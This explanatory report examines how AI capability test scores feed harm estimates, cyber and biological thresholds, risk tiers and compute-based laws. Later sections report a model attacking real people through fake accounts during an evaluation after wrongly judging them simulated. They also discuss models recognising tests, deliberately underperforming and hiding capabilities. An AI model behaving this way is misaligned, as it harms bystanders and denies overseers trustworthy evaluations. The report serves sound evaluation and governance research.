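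Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from large companies. Two percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3 percent succeed, which raises the expected harm to $225 million. AI has added $125 million before applying the release factor. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The other $25 million arises because the two increases multiply.

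Anterola and colleagues assume a factor of 2 for open weights, because people can copy them and strip out their safeguards. That would double the added harm to $250 million. They assume a factor of 0.009 for this kind of attacker if only vetted customers have access, which would make the added harm about $1.1 million.

An attack usually has several stages, and P is the product of their success rates, each estimated assuming the earlier stages worked. In the paper's example of an attack on a corporate network, attackers get in 60 percent of the time, run their code 50 percent, gain higher privileges 70 percent and move to other machines 65 percent. They then collect data 90 percent of the time, get it out 85 percent and profit from it or do damage 80 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a P of 8.4 percent. If AI raised the chance of moving between machines from 65 to 80 percent, P would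 rise to 10.3 percent.

Multiplying the chances of success is wrong where attackers can choose between routes. If an intruder can try both a deceptive email with a 40 percent chance of success and a software flaw with a 30 percent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 percent.

### The cyber estimate and the proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues take as their baseline the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from bulk phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. They assume that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 2 to 20 percent, depending on the kind of attack. For attacks on corporate networks, they assume that 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, because Mythos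 Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in six of ten runs.

The result is $67.9 billion a year in added harm if anyone can buy access. It varies with the baseline and the form of release:

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
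| Anyone, on the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because California's figure refers to a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from many small ones. To reduce the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1.5 percent of its level with public access.

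The proposed floor, a common minimum that companies could exceed, is much simpler than this calculation. Its lowest step would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes all of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Higher steps would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into hardened targets. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the lowest step in April 2026. In fact, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that Mythos Preview could cross.

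The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But one success is still enough to meet this requirement, however many runs there are. The chance of triggering the floor therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the range 5 percent of the time would trigger it in 40 percent of ten-run tests and 79 percent of 30-run tests. Anterola and colleagues say that testers must fix the number of runs in advance, but they don't propose one.

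A bigger weakness is that the floor does not follow from the harm estimate. The calculation would give $49.9 billion even for a model that never completed the range, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes that the range doesn't test. By the $1 billion standard, such a model would already be far too harmful to release publicly. Anterola and colleagues reply that they based the floor on the change from no completions before 2026 to some, which they consider a real change in capability, and not on the dollar figures. Errors in the estimate therefore don't affect the floor, but the conversion hasn't served its purpose, which was to find the capability at which harm crosses an acceptable limit.

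GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from July 2026, comes closer by starting from one specific capability, the ability to develop exploits that would let a data-destroying worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. GovAI also surveyed security experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage during 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

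### Measured inputs and assumptions

Only two of the main inputs to the cyber estimate come from data:

| Input | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Total cost of cybercrime | Surveys and spending figures |
| Success rate of AI-assisted attacks on corporate networks | Ten runs on a cyber range |
| Division of the cost among ten kinds of attack | Assumption, fitted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | Assumption |
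| Success rates of other AI-assisted attacks | Assumption |
| Release factors | Assumption |

Even the two measured inputs are uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Their own estimate, based on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security, has a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes about $100 billion of spending on defence, which a successful attack doesn't directly cause, and leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

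Success on the cyber range may not carry over to real networks. The range results give an estimated success rate of 60 percent for attacks on a corporate network, about seven times the 8.4 percent estimate from multiplying the success rates of the stages. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy but do not resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, again because common crimes account for most of it.

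The $67.9 billion also covers only the additional attempts. In the extortion example, this would mean counting the $75 million from the 500 new attempts, which succeed 3 percent of the time, and leaving out the added harm from the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often. If existing criminals also achieved the higher success rates that the paper assumes for less sophisticated attacks and attacks on corporate networks, the total would be about $164 billion.

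SaferAI's attempt to get such numbers from experts shows how hard they are to improve. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how an AI model able to solve particular test tasks would change each part of a ransomware attack, then discussed their answers and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Anterola and colleagues took the stage probabilities for their corporate-network example from this study.

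A tenfold error would change some conclusions but not others. If the true harm from public access is a tenth of the estimate, it is still $6.8 billion, well above $1 billion. The finding about vetted customers is much weaker, because harm ten times the $0.32 billion estimate would be $3.2 billion, which is also above $1 billion. With a tenfold error in either direction, safeguards might have to cut exposure to 15 percent of the public level or to 0.15 percent, and a company could probably meet the first target far more easily than the second. Anterola and colleagues accept these limits and make a strong claim only about public access.

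They also calculate gross harm, without subtracting the harm that defenders prevent by using AI to find and fix flaws. If AI-assisted defence prevented half the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that added harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. This reasonably supports the conclusion about public access, provided that AI doesn't also help defenders against the more skilled attacks.

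Whether $1 billion is the right limit is a separate question. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2 percent rise in cybercrime would add $1 billion, a 2 percent rise $10 billion and a 20 percent rise $100 billion. The central estimate for public access exceeds the first two amounts but not the third. The forum post *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* objects that if cybercrime costs more than a trillion dollars, making attackers 1 percent more productive would add over $10 billion, and questions whether meaningful improvements to ordinary software should therefore be banned. This is a good objection to any low limit on gross harm, and a regulator would have to answer it by counting benefits or setting a higher limit.

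Later crime figures also wouldn't settle whether an estimate had been right. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect gradual increases in crime caused by AI. Victims often don't report crimes, and definitions change.

### Why biology gets no number

The three developers' lower biological thresholds are more alike than their cyber thresholds, since all describe helping people with limited expertise or resources. But there is little evidence for converting the biological thresholds into expected harm. Cyber analysts can at least compare their assumptions with breach reports and results from test ranges, while there have been essentially no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and any casualty estimate is hypothetical.

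Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. They judge that AI already helps with planning almost as much as it can, while physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skills still limit several later stages. If the overall chance of success is the product of the success rates at each stage, doubling any one rate doubles the overall chance, but a rate near 100 percent has little room to rise. Raising one stage from 80 to 100 percent would increase the overall chance by a quarter, while raising another from 5 to 20 percent would quadruple it. Question sets mostly test the early stages, so they miss the later improvements that would increase the overall chance most.

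This is only partly reassuring, because attackers may have several ways to get through a difficult stage, and better design tools and automated laboratories could remove some of the physical obstacles.

A biological floor needs a test that covers the whole process, that independent groups have validated, and that models don't already get top scores on. No existing test meets all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but other groups can't repeat them. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the apparent trend could be due to chance.

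The paper therefore only specifies what a future floor should measure. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. The floor might apply if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results and the improvement was concentrated in the acquisition, preparation and delivery stages.

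Other researchers have given numbers. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues cites estimates of how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Such conditional estimates can help people think about priorities, but a company told to withhold a model could fairly object that nobody can check them.

### A rate-of-progress threshold for AI research

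Automated AI research could worsen many risks at once, so there is no single path to harm to model. Anterola and colleagues instead look for a rate of progress that all three developers' thresholds would cover. Their floor is progress at least five times faster than a fixed earlier trend, sustained for at least three months.

These numbers were chosen to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's, a year at double speed puts a company 12 months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 speed for "several months". If "several" means three, the company makes 15 months' progress in three months, which also puts it 12 months ahead. If it means six, the company is 24 months ahead and the two thresholds are no longer equivalent. Google DeepMind's threshold gives no number.

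To apply the floor, an analyst divides the gain in a company's capability index between two models by the time between them, then divides that rate by the earlier trend. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well below five times.

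This floor is easy to calculate, but it would probably apply too late. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its own acceleration threshold had been met, METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Regulators would have had no trigger at that point, even though the developer said it had reached its own. This is consistent with the design, because a common minimum should be no stricter than any company's own rule. The measure is also based on past progress, so by the time it shows three months at five times the usual speed, the company already has the resulting model and can use it to go faster still.

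The index doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company used more computing power. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever the cause, since society would have less time to adapt.

### Risk tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society a year earlier to consider how to divide AI risks into levels. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose tiers of expected harm, each with responses decided in advance. Unlike Anterola and colleagues, they consider likelihood and severity separately. In their example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable.

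Reporting probability and severity separately preserves information that an expected value loses. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected value, but a government could reasonably treat the second as much worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, because one risk may involve several interacting scenarios.

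Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical tiers for cyber risks, because attacks are common and existing systems record many of them. If a risk is too uncertain for numerical estimates, a regulator would use representative scenarios instead. The top tier would correspond to a scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers to partial harm. Regulators would use capability levels only as a last resort. Biological risks would probably need scenarios for now, which seems more useful than having no tiers until the missing data are available.

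Regulators would also add a safety margin to each tier, with larger margins where measurements are less certain or the potential harm is greater. If a regulator applied a tenfold margin to the $1 billion limit, estimated cyber harm would have to stay below $100 million. Release to vetted customers, with estimated harm of $320 million, would fail that test unless the developer could show that its access controls work better than assumed.

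A regulator could give each tier a risk budget and let developers choose any combination of safeguards that reduces the estimated risk enough, or it could require particular safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the model. A budget gives developers a reason to find cheaper safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. The release factors in the cyber estimate are still assumptions, so required safeguards look like the safer choice for now.

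Caputo and colleagues would reassess a model after release if attackers found a new jailbreak or a way to make the model more capable. They want developers to contribute their technical knowledge and governments to supply information about likely attackers, which companies are poorly placed to collect. But they would leave the question of how much risk to accept to governments and public debate, because companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

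## Why a score may not support a decision

Capability levels and estimates of harm are both based on test scores, so a regulator who relies on either must be able to defend the scores. A company might object that its model scored too high, perhaps because the model had seen the test before. Critics of the company might say the score is too low because the testers gave up too early. The critics' objection, unlike the company's, is no reason to drop a restriction that the score already supports, because it implies that the model is more capable than it appears.

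### Weak elicitation

Testers see only the capabilities they manage to draw out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success on a test proves a model has a capability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Their main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of them. When another group gave the model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. On the hypothetical scale that put K at level 3, the better tools would have moved GPT-4 Turbo from level 1 to level 3, and the extra attempts would have moved it to level 4.

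That model is long obsolete, but newer ones still gain a lot from more computing time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each answer was right. The average gains over the usual budgets were:

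| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

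The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. The gains at the bottom of the table are small partly because the budgets were already large.

Cyber tests seem to be among the most sensitive to the token budget. On a set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8 percent of the cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million. A fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. AISI found that models completed The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step network attack, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could take over such a network.

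*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's ranges and found that each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly the same improvement, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models leveled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A flat curve like Sonnet 4.5's is better evidence of a real limit than a single low score, although different tools might still improve the model's performance.

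Evaluators can deal with much of this problem by stating the conditions of the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, and using the same range for every model when the results feed into safety thresholds. A regulator could then look up the score at the budget available to a particular attacker. Testing at a single small budget is increasingly misleading because newer models make better use of large ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to put in as much effort as realistic attackers would, and to test versions of a model that rarely refuse requests. It also suggests giving results an expiry date, since outsiders often find better prompts and tools within months of a release.

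Barnett and Thiergart accept that a low score could in principle support a decision about misuse risk, because testers need only get more out of the model than attackers can. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a state. They lose most of their advantage if the weights are public, because attackers can then retrain the model too.

### Saturation

When a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows the limits of its abilities. The longest task in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours, so AISI's error bars for the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend very high. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's warning against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. AISI added that the direction and speed of progress were consistent across models, methods and independent data.

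A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, can still support a decision if the threshold is within the test's range. If a duty begins when a model can reliably do 12-hour hacking tasks, a near-perfect score on a test of such tasks shows that the duty applies. Saturation is a problem for higher thresholds, because two models with perfect scores could differ greatly in what else they can do.

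In biology, saturation also deprives developers of an argument for safety. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers have used expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a beginner using a model still does much worse than an expert on a necessary task, that task remains an obstacle. But leading models already outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so developers can no longer make this argument with that test. To show low risk, they now have to argue that the test leaves out something essential.

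Harder tests can replace saturated ones, but they can soon saturate too, as Zero Energy did. A rule that names a test would soon need amending, so someone must have the power to replace the test without changing what the threshold means.

### Contamination

A model can also score too high because its training data contained the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, warns that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Its example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals.

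Contamination could easily change a model's capability level. Suppose 10 of the 50 exercises that K attempted had appeared in its training data, and K solved all 10. It would then have solved 21 of the other 40, or 52.5 percent. K's overall score of 62 percent puts it at level 3, but its score on the unfamiliar exercises would put it at level 2.

How much memorisation matters depends on what the score is meant to predict. A model that has memorised a working attack on a publicly known flaw is useful to criminals, since many organisations are slow to install fixes. But its score would overstate how well it could exploit flaws that nobody has described. OpenAI tried to separate memory from skill in its second V8 test, which used newer flaws.

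Keeping some tasks private is the simplest protection against a test leaking into training data. Bean and colleagues also recommend generating new tasks automatically and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people find copies of the test there. Private tasks also help because, even without a leak, developers tend to adopt whatever techniques raise scores on a popular benchmark, so those scores can rise faster than the underlying ability.

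### Test tasks and real harm

A score is little help if the test measures the wrong thing, even with fresh tasks and a generous budget. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts assess whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, a property called construct validity. They found that 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent came with any evidence of validity.

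The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so its percentages don't necessarily apply to tests that companies and governments build for their own use. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, are much closer to real work than exam questions. But unlike most benchmark designers, testers of dangerous capabilities often can't test the complete real-world task, because that task is the harm they want to prevent.

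Test results can overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that capture-the-flag exercises cover only some aspects of an attack, and that biological tests leave out barriers such as restricted access to materials. The contrast between the protocol-writing and laboratory trials in biology suggests that the gap between test results and actual danger is substantial.

Tests can understate how dangerous a model is. A real setting may allow approaches that the testers never considered. An attacker can also combine a model that has good ideas but can't carry them out with one that can carry out ideas but lacks good ones, and each may look harmless when tested alone.

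OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation. This is some direct evidence that hacking skills carry over from simulated networks to real ones, so it is hard to argue that success on simulated networks is meaningless. But the incident can't be used to estimate what share of real networks a model could breach if it succeeds in 60 percent of runs on a simulated network.

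To estimate that relationship, evaluators need to compare inexpensive tests, such as question sets, with more realistic ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using threat simulations, in which people attempt a large part of an attack with safe substitutes, some with a model's help and some without. If people succeed only with models that score above a certain level on a question set, that level is a reasonable cut-off for later models. The cut-off would always be based on older models, but this is still better than choosing a round number.

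Evaluators can also check whether a model failed because it lacks the ability being tested or because of something irrelevant, such as an awkward answer format, as Bean and colleagues recommend. AISI did this with Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suspecting a test need not lower a model's capability score, just as students don't usually do worse for knowing they are in an exam. Such suspicion is a bigger problem for tests of propensity, which try to find out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

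Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These percentages depend heavily on how such a case is defined. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a regulator who wants to correct a score needs the size of the effect, and a count of affected transcripts doesn't provide it.

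It is also uncertain whether a model's belief that it is being tested raises or lowers its score. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief made the attack seem acceptable. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

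Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is simulated. A model that wrongly decides a real person is simulated can do real damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

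A capability score can understate a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test of hacking skill and does badly on purpose, so that its developer adopts weaker security than is needed. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that this becomes harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding what they know about being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

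Extra training on the tested tasks may bring out an ability that a model is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no human has. Testers can also measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and measured how well the models could tell such tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is stronger evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can't tell the two apart.

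### Error near a cut-off

Chance affects every test score, but few benchmark designers report how much. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 16 percent of benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical comparisons.

Suppose a rule restricts any model that can complete The Last Ones at least half the time. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. This gives a 95 percent interval of 7 to 65 percent for its true success rate, so the model could be far below the cut-off or somewhat above it. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the true rate is 50 percent or more is now 11 percent.

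Whether to restrict the model then depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model is above the cut-off, R the cost of wrongly releasing it and C the cost of wrongly restricting it. Restricting has the lower expected cost when

p × R > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + R)

With p at 11 percent, the decision changes with the ratio of the costs:

| Cost of wrongly releasing, relative to wrongly restricting | Restrict if p is above | Decision on Mythos Preview |
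| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Release |
| 5 times | 17% | Release |
| 10 times | 9% | Restrict |
| 100 times | 1% | Restrict |

The model probably falls below the cut-off, but a regulator could still reasonably restrict it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that missing a dangerous capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. But restricting a model has greater downsides than testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable's cyber filters block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. Some of those affected are presumably trying to defend their own systems. Still, a regulator can lift a restriction later, while nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

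More runs would often make the choice easier. If Mythos Preview had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would be 21 to 40 percent, well below the cut-off. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 100 runs at that price would cost $8,500, which is trivial compared with the consequences of either mistake. But extra runs can't narrow an interval that is wide because the test has too few hard tasks, as with METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6.

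Some models' intervals will still include the cut-off, so a rule has to state who bears the burden of proof. It could restrict a model only if the whole interval is above the cut-off, or release one only if the whole interval is below. With three successes in ten, Mythos Preview would be unrestricted under the first rule and restricted under the second. Statisticians can't determine which rule is right, because that depends on how bad it is to restrict a safe model or release a dangerous one.

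### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

The objections differ in whether they undermine high scores, low scores or both:

| Problem | Does it undermine a high score as a reason to add safeguards? | Does it undermine a low score as a reason to remove them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak elicitation | No | Yes, unless testers outdo the likely attackers |
| Deliberate underperformance | No | Yes |
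| Saturation | No, for thresholds within the test's range | Rarely arises, since scores are high |
| Contamination | Yes, until the model succeeds on fresh tasks | No |
| Poor validity | Yes | Yes |
| Too few runs | Yes, but more runs help | Yes, but more runs help |

Only poor validity makes a score unusable for any decision. If the tasks have no known connection to harm, better testing won't fix that. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance make a model score below its true ability, so a low score is weak evidence of safety, but a high score still shows that the model is capable. For example, if a model repeatedly takes over a fresh, realistic network, its developer can't avoid safeguards by arguing that the model would have done it faster with better tools.

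A score can therefore justify adding safeguards even when it can't justify removing them. How strong the evidence must be depends on the safeguard. If checking customers' identities costs a fiftieth as much as the harm from failing to check when the danger is real, the formula supports checking once the chance of danger exceeds 2 percent. Withdrawing a widely used product costs far more, so it needs much stronger evidence.

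Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They also doubt that a low score is good evidence about the next model. Weaker warning signs could appear at the same time as a dangerous capability, rather than well before it as developers hope, for example when somebody finds a better way to use existing models. Barnett and Thiergart think tests can show the latest point at which developers must act, but that waiting for that point is unsafe.

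The Frontier Model Forum is more optimistic and thinks developers have several ways to show that a model poses acceptable risk. One is to show that it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards. This comparison is more robust than an absolute score because testers can treat both models alike, so weak elicitation should affect both. Another is to show that the model lacks a skill that an attack requires.

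The Forum's argument is convincing for a small model far behind the frontier, and requiring proof of an absolute upper limit would mean restricting nearly everything. The argument is weaker for the leading models, because there may be no equally capable model with a safe record to compare them with, and they may have new abilities that old benchmarks miss. The Forum itself cautions that small improvements in scores become harder to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, and that experts can misidentify which skill is essential.

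In two recent decisions, test results affected which capability threshold Anthropic treated as crossed, but Anthropic did not use them to relax safeguards. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but did not reach its higher threshold, which covers novel ones. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, and Anthropic again kept the safeguards.

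If high scores bring new duties but low scores never remove any, developers have a reason to test half-heartedly, because the most thorough tester ends up with the most restrictions. A regulator would have to set minimum testing conditions or have someone else run the tests. Safeguards would also accumulate, including some that block useful work for no benefit, unless other evidence could justify lifting them.

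Some of that evidence could come from actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely less on testing before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. It notes that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, and that it did so more often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. A developer could start with vetted customers and widen access if monitoring found little misuse. That record would be better evidence than a low test score, although a few months of little misuse by vetted customers wouldn't show what criminals would do with the model.

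## How laws and government programmes use capability evidence

Most laws on advanced AI avoid these problems because they don't use capability scores to decide which developers have duties. The European Union, California and New York all start with the amount of computing used to train a model. One US programme starts with a capability score, but the test is secret and taking part is voluntary.

| Regime | What triggers the duties | Who measures | Can a capability score change the outcome? |
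| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests | Yes, in either direction |
| California and New York | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | The developer | Only through the developer's own safety framework |
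| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of cyber capability | The National Security Agency | Yes, but the developer chooses whether to take part |
| White House accord of September 2026 | A company's signature | The company and an auditor it hires | No |

### Training compute as a legal proxy

Lawmakers treat the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a sign of how capable it is likely to be. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold.

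For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Suppose K, the hypothetical model that broke into 31 of 50 simulated networks, has 200 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer has the extra EU duties but not California's. K's hacking score has no effect on either result.

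Lawmakers have good reasons to use compute as a first filter, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. A developer plans the size of a model and its training data in advance, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists, whereas capability tests have to wait until it does. The EU requires notice within two weeks of a developer knowing that it will cross the compute threshold. Two people working from the same records should also get roughly the same total, and elicitation doesn't affect it. Lawmakers also don't have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

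Compute is a much worse measure of how dangerous a model is. Suppose K's developer trains a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens that include many of K's solutions. Training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the smaller model falls below both thresholds even if it breaks into the same 31 networks. Biden's order partly addressed this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

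A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years, and California's threshold would be ten times too high to cover it.

Two models with nearly the same training compute can also differ in their dangerous capabilities. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at hacking by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training, which probably changed its training compute very little. Developers and attackers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more tokens to work with, as McFadyen and colleagues found, and training compute doesn't include those tokens.

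The EU's law has two ways to correct such errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Test results could therefore change a model's legal status in the EU. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but it can't bring an individual model under the law because of its test results.

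### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring these capabilities directly in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

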